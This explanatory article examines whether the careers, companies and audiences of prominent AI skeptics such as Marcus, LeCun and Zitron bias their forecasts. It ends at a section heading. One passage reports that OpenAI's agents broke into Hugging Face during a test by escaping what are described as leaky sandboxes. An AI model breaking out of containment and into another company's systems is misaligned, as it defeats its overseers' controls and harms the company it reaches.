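# Professional and commercial incentives of prominent AI skeptics

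## Who the prominent AI skeptics are and what an incentive is

An AI skeptic is someone who publicly forecasts that current methods of building artificial intelligence will meet limits, stall or disappoint. Most of the argument is about large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further for particular tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known LLM product. Some leaders of LLM companies forecast that LLMs will soon lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or exceed people at nearly any intellectual task. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considers himself "basically 70 to 80% there", according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, and expects AGI within a couple of years.

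Skeptics doubt this, or doubt that the companies can ever pay for it. Several of them also have a rival company, a research programme or a paying readership that stands to gain from their doubt. People often bring this up in arguments about AI, but it is unclear what it proves. To judge whether an interest has biased a forecast, we need to know who made the forecast, what it predicts and what counts as an interest.

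### What the skeptics forecast

A capability skeptic forecasts what AI systems will be able to do, while a commercial skeptic forecasts revenue, profits, valuations or a market crash. These claims are separate because an LLM could improve every year while the company that sells it loses money on every customer, and a company could profit from a model that has stopped improving.

The same person often makes both financial claims and claims about capability. In *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), the podcast host Jon Bateman asked the newsletter writer Ed Zitron whether believing in a bubble requires believing that the technology is bad. Zitron's case was mainly financial. He said that documents he had seen showed OpenAI spending $12.4 billion on inference (running a finished model to produce answers) from the start of 2024 to September 2025, which he reckoned was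 two or three times the company's revenue. But he also said that the models had stopped getting better and that what existed then was about all there would ever be, which is a capability forecast that needs its own evidence.

Other skeptics object to what AI does to society and don't forecast a stall. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote the 2025 book *The AI Con*, mostly belong in this group. In the interview *Taking on the AI Con* (Hendrix, 2025), they talk about working conditions, unions, scientific peer review, public services and the electricity that data centres use. Tech Policy Lab's *Duo critically analyzes AI claims in new book* reports that they advise "strategic refusal", which means saying no when technology companies ask people for their data or want them to use AI products. Nearly all of this could be right even if AI improved exactly as fast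 as OpenAI hopes. But Bender also made a claim about capability. She told Hendrix that it makes no sense to expect a bigger model with more text and more training time to turn into something smarter than people. That claim is hard to check because it has no date attached.

The eight people below cover most of the range.

| Who | Occupation | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist, professor emeritus at New York University, author | No AGI in 2026 or 2027; it will come later and will need ideas beyond LLMs |
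| Yann LeCun | Computer scientist, professor at New York University, executive chairman of AMI Labs | LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence; another approach can, but probably not within five years |
| Ed Zitron | Newsletter writer, head of a public relations firm | The AI bubble will burst and OpenAI will collapse under its losses |
| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Professor of linguistics at the University of Washington; director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute | No dated stall; AI will make many jobs worse rather than replace them |
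| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Researchers at Princeton University | AI will transform the economy, but over decades |
| Rodney Brooks | Roboticist, professor emeritus at MIT, company founder | Through 2035, LLMs will need other mechanisms to keep them in check, and robot hands will stay far behind human ones |

### Where they disagree

These skeptics do not all hold the same position. LeCun, for example, is sure that AI can reach human level but thinks the industry has chosen the wrong approach. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he calls it "complete BS" to expect human-level intelligence from LLMs. His alternative is the world model, an AI system's internal model that predicts how an environment will change, including after an action the system is considering. A system with such a model could plan by predicting the results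 of several possible actions and choosing among them. LeCun objects that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of what they do. He said that, at the very best, people might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path.

Marcus favours a different remedy, neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks (the type of program behind LLMs) with explicit rules, symbols or ordinary programs. He explained the idea to Communications of the ACM using psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two systems of thought: LLMs resemble the fast, reflexive system, classical AI resembles the slow, step-by-step one, and a human mind uses both. So he does not expect LLMs to vanish. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, a reply to a technology journalist, he writes that AGI "will come, just not soon", and that LLMs will be one tool among many.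 He has also made commercial forecasts, including that 2025 would be remembered as the year of the peak bubble.

Marcus and LeCun have mostly been opponents, though both think that LLMs alone won't lead to human-level AI. In *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (Kaspersen, 2021), Marcus recalls that LeCun dismissed his 2018 critique of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) as mostly wrong. Marcus accuses LeCun of playing down AI's risks. Someone who doubts AI's capabilities can still think it harmful, and Marcus thinks that an unreliable system is dangerous because it is unreliable, for instance if an army uses it to choose targets. As recently as October 2026, he was warning that AI will cost lives (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

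Narayanan and Kapoor fit the word "skeptic" least well. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades", and he wants governments to promote diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use. Quartz compares Narayanan and Kapoor's view to the history of the printing press and electricity, which changed the world piecemeal. The essay *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* interprets Narayanan as expecting a gradual climb to something like AGI within a few decades. If that interpretation is right, he and the optimists expect nearly the same outcome but disagree about how soon it will come.

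Brooks directed MIT's AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and has founded several robot companies, including iRobot (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he also addresses speed, arguing that research ideas, hype, large deployments and changes to the whole economy each move at their own pace, and that people go wrong when they assume one pace for all of them. He bases his forecast about LLMs on how they work. He says an LLM learns a probability distribution over the next word, given the question and the words so far, so the result sounds like an answer whether or not it is true. He thinks more training won't necessarily fix this, so he expects useful products to come from companies that find ways to constrain the model. He cites coding assistants as a case where this has already brought real progress.

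Their own labels vary too. Marcus calls himself one of the better-known "AI skeptics". Others have called him a contrarian, including Joyner (2017) in the headline *NYU's Gary Marcus is an Artificial Intelligence Contrarian*. Stern Strategy Group, an agency that offers him to clients as an adviser, describes him as having a "realist's perspective" and as a skeptic "not of AI itself". Brooks says he prefers to think of himself as a realist. According to KQED, Bender and Hanna have taken pride in the title "AI hype busters".

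### Stakes, motives and errors

A stake is a documented gain or loss that depends on what a person says or on how AI turns out. It has two forms, which people often confuse.

A person with a stake in the outcome gains or loses money depending on what happens. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the software engineer Dan Luu says that if AI does well, he gains only what any holder of broad index funds gains. Millions of people are in that position, so a skeptic with an ordinary pension probably has a small stake against his own forecast. LeCun's stake is much larger and favors his forecast, because it is in a company that raised over $1 billion to build world models.

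A stake in the statement is a gain or loss that depends on what someone says. For example, Marcus is listed with Stern Strategy Group. Any fee from that work depends on clients wanting to hear his view of AI, and he keeps the fee whether or not AI later stalls. Marcus also writes that his skepticism has brought him ridicule from several of the most powerful people in the field and hate mail from their followers.

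Someone who owns shares that rise only if LLMs fail has a strong reason to find out whether they will, while someone who is paid to say LLMs will fail gets the money long before anyone knows. Founders tend to have both incentives at once, because investors have to believe in the company before it can benefit from LLMs failing.

A stake is different from a motive, which is why a person makes a forecast, and from an error, which is how far the forecast turned out to be from the truth. Marcus's agency listing is a stake, and anyone can look it up. His motive has to be inferred; he says, "I write what I believe, often at great personal cost", and no outsider can check that directly. Whether his forecast that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027 is an error can be settled only once people agree on what would count as AGI. Knowing one of these things does not establish the others, and many bad arguments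 treat a stake as proof of a motive.

### How a stake and a forecast come together

Suppose that someone forecasts a stall and also gains from saying so. There are at least three ways this could have come about.

The stake may have shaped the belief without any dishonesty. A founder who works every day on a rival method will notice each failure of LLMs and may be slow to learn of their successes.

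Or the belief may have led to the stake, which is a selection effect. A scientist who concludes that LLMs are a dead end has a reason to start a company that builds something else, in which case the company is a sign of conviction. Selection also affects whole groups. Quartz complains that moderate researchers rarely get public attention because their views are less dramatic than predictions of salvation or extinction. If that's right, the skeptics the public hears from could be more extreme than skeptics in general, even if none of them has slanted a forecast.

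Or the person may be saying what they don't believe. This is the most serious charge, and the one that needs the best evidence.

Dates are the easiest evidence to get. Marcus told Kaspersen that in the early 1990s he was comparing neural networks with how children learn the English past tense, and that in the late 1990s he published a paper on a flaw in the networks. They could handle new cases close to the examples they had learned from (interpolation) but not cases far from them (extrapolation). He made the same complaint in a 2001 book and again in *The New Yorker* in 2012. His companies, the first of which he sold to Uber in 2016, came later, so they can't be the source of his belief.

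Even so, a stake that did not create a belief can still sustain it. An academic who has argued one thing for thirty years also has a reputational commitment, because he would lose standing if he gave up the forecast he is known for. That commitment began to form long before any company did.

Evidence that a stake shaped someone's beliefs would include forecasts that grew gloomier after the person acquired it, or a tendency to revise quickly on bad news for LLMs and slowly on good news. The best evidence would be a comparison with people of similar training and no stake, who ought to forecast much the same thing if the stake has no effect. Such people are hard to find, because so many of those who understand these systems well either work for the companies that build them or compete with them. The same career often gives a person both expertise and a stake. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January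 1, 2018 Predictions*, says that he can speak about robots in real homes "with conviction" because a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in them.

Evidence of insincerity could include private messages that contradict a skeptic's public forecast, or a portfolio full of shares the skeptic says will crash. Without such evidence, the accusation is a guess. Marcus's assurance that he writes what he believes is relevant only to the charge of insincerity. A stake could still have shaped his beliefs, because someone whose beliefs were shaped that way would truthfully say the same thing.

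A record of errors alone can't identify their cause either. Three founders might predict that LLMs will stall, one because he talked himself into it, one because he honestly expected it all along, and one without ever believing it. If LLMs keep improving, all three will have been wrong in the same direction.

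## Three views on whether skeptics' incentives matter

People on every side of the AI debate accuse their opponents of having a stake in what they say. Some think skeptics profit from telling an audience that AI is failing. Others answer that nearly all the money goes to people who say AI is succeeding, so it is misleading to treat the two sides' incentives as equal. A third group would drop the accusation and judge arguments and track records instead, because anyone can make it against anyone. Most of the arguments for each view appeared in three online quarrels that began in 2019, 2024 and 2025.

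### Skepticism pays

After attending a conference in Berkeley on the future of AI in late 2024, the technology journalist Casey Newton published *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* in Platformer that December. He wrote that critics inside the field think AI is "real and dangerous", while critics outside the field think it is "fake and sucks". Newton agrees with the insiders.

In Newton's summary, the outsiders argue that LLMs only predict text and don't understand concepts as people do. They also argue that making the models bigger is bringing smaller and smaller gains, and that developers may never find a way around that, so the technology companies will probably never earn back what they have spent. Newton replies that OpenAI had just claimed 300 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and that the outsiders focus on what AI does worst while engineers keep improving what it does best. Marcus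 had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, got wrong, and GPT-4 later got them right. Marcus told Newton that developers had probably trained the newer models on his published examples, and that the models still fail on slight variations. Newton also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who in 2022 described a cycle in which a skeptic finds a trivial task that a new model fails, a bigger model does the task, and the skeptic finds another one.

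Newton describes skepticism as comforting for the reader and a source of prominence for the writer, but he never claims that skeptics do it for money. In his subtitle, he calls it "fun" to say that AI is fake, and he thinks people like believing that it will soon go away. Marcus, he writes, gained prominence by telling "anyone who will listen" that AI is overhyped, and his academic credentials make the outsiders' case look rigorous. Newton worries that comfortable people don't prepare. He quotes Amazon's security chief, who said that hostile attempts against the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months.

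The security researcher Michał Zalewski, whom Luu quotes in his 2026 review of Zitron's predictions, gives a fuller account of how attention could bias people without their lying or even noticing. Zalewski says that nobody gets many podcast or television invitations by explaining that the market could go either way. A provocative claim brings attention, so the person makes a more provocative one, and after enough rounds it has stopped being an opinion and become "a personal brand". Zalewski thinks this is why Zitron's blog is so popular.

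Luu observes that readers cite Zitron as the man who looked at the numbers, and that they seem to like having someone on their side who is as angry as they are and also has figures. He says another critic of AI, who writes as whitequark and whose reasoning he respects, has a far smaller audience than Zitron. If that is typical, readers are choosing certainty over care, and writers who want an audience will learn to offer certainty.

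Kelsey Piper makes a harsher case in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*. She puts Zitron's newsletter at a reported 80,000 subscribers and dates his case for a bubble to March 2024. Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic* reproduces her main complaint that Zitron doubts so many things at once (that AI has uses, that the revenue is real, that companies will build the data centres they have announced) that he can't sort the plausible doubts from the implausible ones. She thinks continuing to treat people's use of AI as a mystery is "just lying to your audience".

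Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has questioned Marcus's honesty in similar terms. After Marcus attacked one of his essays, Altman said he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest", according to Wilkins in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*. Altman was suggesting bad faith, but his remark didn't link it to Marcus's income.

The argument takes another form for skeptics who run companies. If investors lose faith in AI, they will still want to put some money into it, and they will look for a firm that even the doubters trust. A founder with a long public record of doubting is very well placed to offer one. A participant in an online discussion of AI forecasts made this point in 2019 and added that someone with this strategy would never need to say anything false, only to choose which true things to emphasise.

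### The money is on the other side

Marcus answered Newton the next day. He said that being ridiculed by Altman, Brockman, Elon Musk, LeCun and others is not much fun, and that AI's promoters use such ridicule to insulate themselves from criticism. He also found it odd to hear skeptics described as comforting, since they spend much of their time documenting risks.

Marcus's larger complaint is about where the money goes. He put investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video, including LLMs) at more than $200 billion, and said that "the whole ballgame" is whether this is the right path to AI. Systems that combine generative methods with older ones have had far less; his example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Marcus doesn't compare the $200 billion with his own earnings. A skeptic may have a newsletter, some speaking fees and a book, while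 an investment of that size gives many people a reason to believe in generative AI.

Marcus also cited Satya Nadella and Sundar Pichai, who run Microsoft and Google, because they can see data that outsiders can't. By his account, both had recently said that the field would probably need new breakthroughs. It is also hard to attribute that admission to an incentive, because their companies had spent heavily on the existing approach and stood to lose if investors came to doubt it.

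Newton defended himself in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. Marcus replied in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, where he conceded that "obviously I have a horse in the race" and promoted neurosymbolic AI, which he said was coming into fashion at last. He also admitted that, sooner than he had expected, computers solved Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to resolve.

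But Marcus thinks optimists get away with far more than this. Cruise, a driverless-car company, had put $9 billion into its cars and had just shut its robotaxi business. Microsoft's chief technology officer had denied in July that returns were diminishing, five months before his boss, Nadella, suggested that they were. Marcus says optimists never apologise for such things and never predict specifically how their systems will fail.

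Marcus says nobody makes them because technology journalists stay too close to the industry. He quotes Zitron, who accused Newton of writing down whatever Mark Zuckerberg said about the metaverse "as a means of retaining access". Access to powerful people also gives reporters a stake in what they write, though an unpaid one, because they can lose it by writing the wrong thing. Newton has since disclosed a closer tie. He says at the start of his 2026 Platformer column *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it* that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The column appeared more than a year after his argument with Marcus and is not evidence about his position in 2024.

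Other writers sided with Marcus. Edward Ongweso Jr. complained that Newton had shown no curiosity about what the technology companies were spending a quarter of a trillion dollars on, or why. Karpf, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, accepted that AI is real but called the hype manufactured. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* went further, saying that some skeptics have suffered "severe career consequences" while the industry cultivates critics of its own who distract people from the root of the problem. If so, many skeptics have an incentive to keep quiet, and those who speak up act against their own professional interests.

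Bender and Hanna describe the same imbalance in where investors put their money. Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract from *The AI Con*, reports that venture capitalists put $27.1 billion into AI and machine learning companies in the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of everything they invested. Many of the start-ups had no clear way of making money. Anthropic had earlier raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder later convicted of fraud. Bender and Hanna write, "dress something up as AI and investments flow". They also criticize people who warn that AI could kill everyone. In their interview with KQED, they describe these "doomers" and AI's boosters as flip sides of the same coin, since both tell the public that the technology is enormously powerful.

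Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* had made a more general version of this argument. Taylor argued that several pressures push people toward short timelines, meaning forecasts that AGI will arrive soon. Problems that might be urgent attract nearly all the effort, even if they might also be distant. People who think AGI is close also have a reason to keep their thinking secret, in case it helps somebody build AGI, so outsiders can't check their reasoning. She also thought that AI researchers' criticisms of Marcus on Twitter mostly didn't show he was wrong about the limits of deep learning, but still made short timelines look more credible.

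The essay drew many replies, and several are as good as the essay. One person objected to the word "scam" because it suggests lying, while the essay mostly described bias that people don't notice in themselves. Taylor answered that a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not the man running it knows what he is doing. Another reply was that universities and think tanks sell advice, so they do well whenever a new technology seems both promising and dangerous. Someone else thought she had the direction of the bias backwards. They argued that researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed, worried that hype would damage their credibility, so the respectable thing to say in 2019 was that AGI was far away. Taylor agreed that this pressure existed and said one could model it alongside the others. One critic she had quoted, who was more doubtful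 about AGI than Marcus was, said she had taken him slightly out of context. She apologised and added a note.

Six years later, a participant said that the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI. Taylor agreed that she had underestimated its progress, but stood by her forecast that no AI would improve itself explosively before 2037. She may well have been right about the pressure to exaggerate, in which case the people under the most pressure were also closer to the truth about how far AI would get.

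### Anyone can accuse anyone

One of Taylor's readers told her he could imagine an equally persuasive essay proving bias toward long timelines, or toward either American political party. She disagreed, but the same objection came up again in a dispute about people who are not skeptics.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu attacked the case that AI is likely to destroy humanity. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that openly works to speed up AI. Their main target was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, warn that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. When someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, a reader objected that the founders had huge personal gains at stake. He compared companies like theirs to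 tobacco companies and thought such people should get less airtime.

Another reader replied that MIRI is open to the same charge. It depends on donations, which would probably stop if its leaders announced that the danger was small. This reader thought MIRI's staff might even be the more dependent group, because people who can build AI systems could move into making them safe, while a career spent warning of extinction doesn't lead to other work. The reader didn't believe either group was arguing for money, but said that outsiders can't know and that people make the accusation only against those they already disagree with.

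Many people thought the comparison was unfair. They said a salary is small next to the stakes that founders of a successful AI company would hold, and that Yudkowsky and Soares could find well-paid work elsewhere. Yudkowsky wrote that a donor had once given him savings partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, first in 2001, when he decided AI might need to be made safe and told a major funder who had been paying for faster progress, and again in the early 2020s, when he gave up hope that technical safety work would finish in time.

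Barnett agreed that he stood to gain far more from his views than Yudkowsky did, and that outsiders could plausibly suspect his motives. But he had argued against AI doom in hundreds of posts and conversations since at least 2023, and he says he had no plan to start a company until shortly before he did. He said that if he were after money, he could have kept quiet, or founded a company that advertised its concern for safety and did the same work. He thinks people care much more about what their friends believe than about money, and gives the example of billionaires who campaign for higher taxes.

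The best reply to Barnett was that all this clears him only of deliberate deception, since people will give up a lot to keep a flattering view of themselves. The same limit applies to Marcus's and Yudkowsky's assurances of sincerity. People who want to stop arguing about motives are making this point.

Another comment in the exchange said that both skeptics and enthusiasts have a financial reason to believe that AI matters, and that the real gap in earnings is between people with strong views about AI and people with strong views about malaria. Zitron's readers subscribe because AI is in the news. If everybody lost interest in AI, skeptics and enthusiasts would both lose much of their audience.

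Luu finds the same habits among optimists. He thinks Zitron most resembles the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted extremely fast progress for decades and makes new predictions when the old ones fail. Kurzweil's admirers cite an accuracy of 86%, but Luu checked the same predictions and got 7%. If anyone who is bold and certain gets attention, then optimists get it too, and only checking the predictions can show who deserved it.

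The philosopher Josh May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, reaches a similar conclusion about the writers and artists who attack AI. He suspects that some of them reason from what they want to be true, but says this doesn't refute their arguments. They are also experts in the institutions that AI is supposed to be damaging. Their position might distort their view or sharpen it, and May thinks the only way to find out is to examine the arguments.

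### What the three views disagree about

Some of this is a difference in temperament, but underneath it are six questions on which evidence or argument could change someone's mind.

1. Does work on a rival approach change a person's forecasts? Marcus's criticisms of neural networks are older than his companies, and Barnett says the same of his opinions and Mechanize. What remains open is whether either man would have changed his mind by now if he'd had nothing to lose.

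2. Do audiences reward forecasts of failure? Zalewski thinks they reward anything bold. Marcus reports mostly abuse. Both could be true of the same writer, who might have hostile strangers and loyal subscribers, so it matters how much skeptics actually earn this way and whether a careful skeptic earns less than a reckless one.

3. Do skeptics revise their views when they miss? In Alexander's cycle they just find a harder test. Marcus says that he was always predicting a general kind of error, and that a model which gets one published example right may still make errors of that kind. He needs some way to say in advance what would count as the general problem being solved, or nobody will be able to tell his account from Alexander's.

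4. Are the stakes comparable with those of lab leaders, some of whom have fortunes tied to their companies? Bender and Hanna's figures concern a whole industry, and an individual's incentive depends on what he personally would win or lose. Someone with a modest income that comes entirely from one opinion may be under more pressure than a rich man who could retire tomorrow.

5. Do the errors lean toward the interests? If incentives distort forecasts on both sides, skeptics should turn out too gloomy and lab leaders too hopeful. Taylor's own experience is a warning here, since she worried about pressure toward short timelines and then found that she had been too pessimistic about progress.

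6. Does a motive bear on truth at all? May says that a motive can't refute an argument. The reader who compared AI companies to tobacco companies was asking for something weaker, which is that we listen less to people with a great deal to gain. That is easier to defend for a bare forecast than for an argument, because a stranger can check each step of an argument but has to take a bare forecast largely on trust.

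## Research careers and companies built on a rival approach

LeCun and Marcus both say that LLMs alone won't lead to human-level AI, and both have spent much of their working lives on other approaches, which compete with scaled-up language models for credit, staff and funds. This very likely affects what they expect to happen, though the effect might be small. Their expectations must also partly explain their choice of approach, since people generally pick one because they think it will work.

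### How a rival approach could tilt a forecast

A researcher who has spent twenty years on robots that learn from video has skills that are worth most if that line of work succeeds. If LLMs turn out to be enough, much of what she knows becomes obsolete, while people who can train LLMs get rich. Meta offered as much as $100 million to lure top researchers from its rivals, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, and LeCun describes the company's new AI recruits as "completely LLM-pilled".

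A researcher working on a rival approach competes with LLM researchers for money and colleagues. LeCun says his current company, AMI Labs, grew out of a project inside Facebook AI Research, the laboratory he joined Facebook to launch in 2013. Mark Zuckerberg supported the project. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that Meta, as Facebook had become, then focused on catching up with its competitors and became a worse place to do this work. A researcher in that position can see any good news about LLMs as a reason for someone to cut her budget.

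LeCun also stands to gain credit for being right. He built the convolutional neural network in the late 1980s, and phone cameras and medical scanners still use the design, as Dina (2026) points out in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. Neural networks were then out of fashion for much of the time until 2018, when he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Someone who has held out against the majority once and won has learned that holding out works, and he would get far more credit for a second victory than for agreeing with everybody.

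A researcher's daily work would affect her view of LLMs even if she cared nothing for money or fame. She designs her tests around what her own approach is supposed to do well. If she works on robots, she spends her days watching LLMs misjudge where a cup will fall, and she rarely watches one repair a large computer program overnight. She could report everything she sees honestly and still have an unrepresentative sample of what LLMs can do.

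Skeptics whose careers or companies depend on a rival approach have an incentive to predict that LLMs will stall and their own approach will succeed. They have no such incentive to be pessimistic about AI in general, since a founder who convinced investors that all of AI was a bubble would struggle to fund his own company. Any bias may therefore make their forecasts too pessimistic about LLMs and too optimistic about the approach they favour, whereas a general pessimist would be gloomy about both. People can resist this incentive. François Chollet, who co-founded a company on a rival approach, has moved his own forecast of AGI closer.

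### LeCun before and after AMI Labs

LeCun voiced his doubts about five years before his company existed. In October 2020, when he was Facebook's chief AI scientist, he wrote that trying to reach intelligence by scaling up language models was like "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon". He said this might break altitude records, but reaching the moon requires a completely different approach. He was discussing OpenAI's GPT-3, which he called entertaining and "perhaps mildly useful as a creative help", according to The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020).

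LeCun set out his alternative in a June 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, on how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals do. It proposes a design for systems that predict and plan, with the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, as a central part. A typical generative model learns by predicting the missing data in full, such as the next word or every pixel of the next image. JEPA first turns its input into a compressed, abstract description, then predicts the abstract description of what comes next. From a video of a car on a windy street, it can learn where the car is going without predicting how each leaf will move. LeCun thinks this is closer to how animals understand the world.

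By 2025, LeCun's opinion of LLMs had become awkward for his employer. In 2020 he had been criticising another company's product, which probably did him little harm at Facebook. Now Meta was spending heavily on LLMs of its own, and after a reorganisation he reported to Alexandr Wang, whom Meta had hired to run its most advanced models. LeCun told the *Financial Times* that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would have liked him to stop telling the world that LLMs were a dead end on the way to superintelligence. "I'm not gonna change my mind because some dude thinks I'm wrong," he said, adding that his integrity as a scientist wouldn't allow it. This is his own account, given as he was leaving, but it fits the public record, because he had said on a podcast earlier that year, while still at Meta, that scaling LLMs would not be enough.

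LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta. He said he was starting a company to "continue" a research programme he had pursued for years at Meta and New York University (Smith, 2025, *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation*). Meta agreed to be a partner but not an investor. On 10 March 2026, his company, AMI Labs, announced that it had raised $1.03 billion, about twice what LeCun had originally wanted. Investors valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment, or about $4.5 billion after it. Oreskovic (2026) calls it Europe's largest ever seed round, which is a company's first big sale of shares.

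LeCun had been publicly calling LLMs a dead end for five years before AMI Labs existed, so his stake in the company can't be why he first came to that view. The company looks much more like a result of the view. His employer bet on LLMs, and he left to act on his belief that they were a dead end.

The dates are less useful for judging his professional stake, which is much older than the company. In 2020 he already ran research that competed with language models for attention, and some of his evidence came from friends. He supported his verdict on GPT-3 by citing a healthcare test of the model by Nabla, a medical technology firm that two of his former Facebook colleagues had co-founded. Nabla found that GPT-3 could help with simple administrative work but made basic errors in diagnosis and gave reckless mental health advice. OpenAI had itself warned against using the model that way. One of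 Nabla's founders, Alexandre LeBrun, is now the chief executive of AMI Labs, and Nabla is its first partner. These ties don't make the test wrong, but they show how someone can have a circle of trusted people who share his doubts long before any of them has a financial reason to.

A better test is whether his forecasts for LLMs became more pessimistic once he had a company to promote. Some of what he says about them has become more favourable. He called GPT-3 mildly useful in 2020, but in June 2026 he said that LLMs were superhuman at translation and some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* argues that his message softened slightly when the company launched, because he now presented world models as a complement to LLMs as well as a replacement. But his forecast for LLMs hasn't changed.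 His aeroplane comparison allows for this, since LLMs could keep improving without getting closer to human level, just as aeroplanes could keep breaking altitude records without getting closer to reaching the moon. This may be a correct description of the technology, but it also means that almost nothing LLMs do before reaching human level could count against his view.

His exact forecast is also unclear, because he words it differently at different times. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, according to Observer, he said that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". French Tech Journal quotes him in the same conversation saying there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. If LLMs reached human-level intelligence in fifteen years, that would fit the first statement but contradict the second.

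A third version concerns text. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家) gives LeCun's arithmetic. All the public text on the internet comes to perhaps 20 to 30 trillion tokens (a token is roughly a word), and at three bytes each he rounds this to 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of about 115 terabytes. A small child has therefore taken in as much data by sight as the largest models get from text. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. Even if he is right, he could still be wrong about the companies he criticises, because many of their models now learn from images too. His calculation also gives every second of sight equal weight, however little the child learns from it.

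LeCun's forecasts for his own approach matter just as much. When AMI Labs announced its funding, he told the news agency AFP that it aimed to produce "fairly universal intelligent systems" within three to five years, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn* (2026). He wanted AMI to become the main provider of intelligent systems. The company had no product or revenue and planned to spend its first year on research. Three weeks later, at Brown, he was far more cautious. He forecast a good path within five years at the very best, and added that AI had been harder than expected for seventy years. These statements could be consistent, because a goal isn't a forecast and "fairly universal" could fall well short of human. Still, he was more hopeful when he announced the funding than when he lectured at a university, as we'd expect if the need to attract money affects what he says.

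Some of LeCun's statements seem to go against his company's interests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that OpenAI's sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". If better sandboxes are enough, customers have one less reason to wait for AMI to sell them AI that can foresee the results of its actions. He could instead have called the break-in proof that LLM agents are inherently unsafe, since he had told the Brown audience that acting without being able to predict the consequences might be dangerous.

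In the same interview, LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism, the movement that has long worried about AI destroying humanity. In November he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2 so that governments would outlaw open models, which anyone can download and run, and leave him in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* reports Amodei's position that he left OpenAI because of his convictions about where more powerful AI was heading and that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open models. LeCun is inferring Amodei's motive from his stake in the debate over open models. Others could draw the same inference about LeCun, who has his own stake in that debate as chief science adviser to Project Tapestry, which wants to build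 a shared global model.

Yann LeCun has financial and professional reasons to keep arguing that LLMs won't reach human level. He is executive chairman of AMI Labs and, as a founder, presumably owns a good part of it. If he publicly reversed his position, he would contradict what he told his investors, disappoint the researchers who left Meta and Google DeepMind to join him, and make it harder to raise more money for a company that may go years without much revenue. He would also have to retract one of the best-known opinions in his field.

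But the financial cost may be lower than it looks. AMI wants to sell to factories, hospitals and robot makers, which could want a good world model even if LLMs became excellent at everything else. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs, another company in this area, sold to the chip maker AMD for about $8.2 billion in September 2026, as Gulf News' *AMD buys firm founded by AI 'godmother' Fei-Fei Li* reports. The sale didn't depend on LLMs failing. Nvidia, which invested in AMI, earns enormous sums from selling chips to LLM companies, so it was probably betting that world models would be useful as well, not that LLMs would stall.

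In August 2026, LeCun also joined 224 Ventures, a fund with more than $100 million in assets that buys stakes in young AI companies. *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund is interested mainly in AI applications, along with robotics, infrastructure and researchers who can build models cheaply. Some of those companies may well depend on LLMs. A general collapse of confidence in AI would hurt both this fund and AMI, which is another reason to expect him to be pessimistic only about his rivals.

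### Marcus and the argument for symbols

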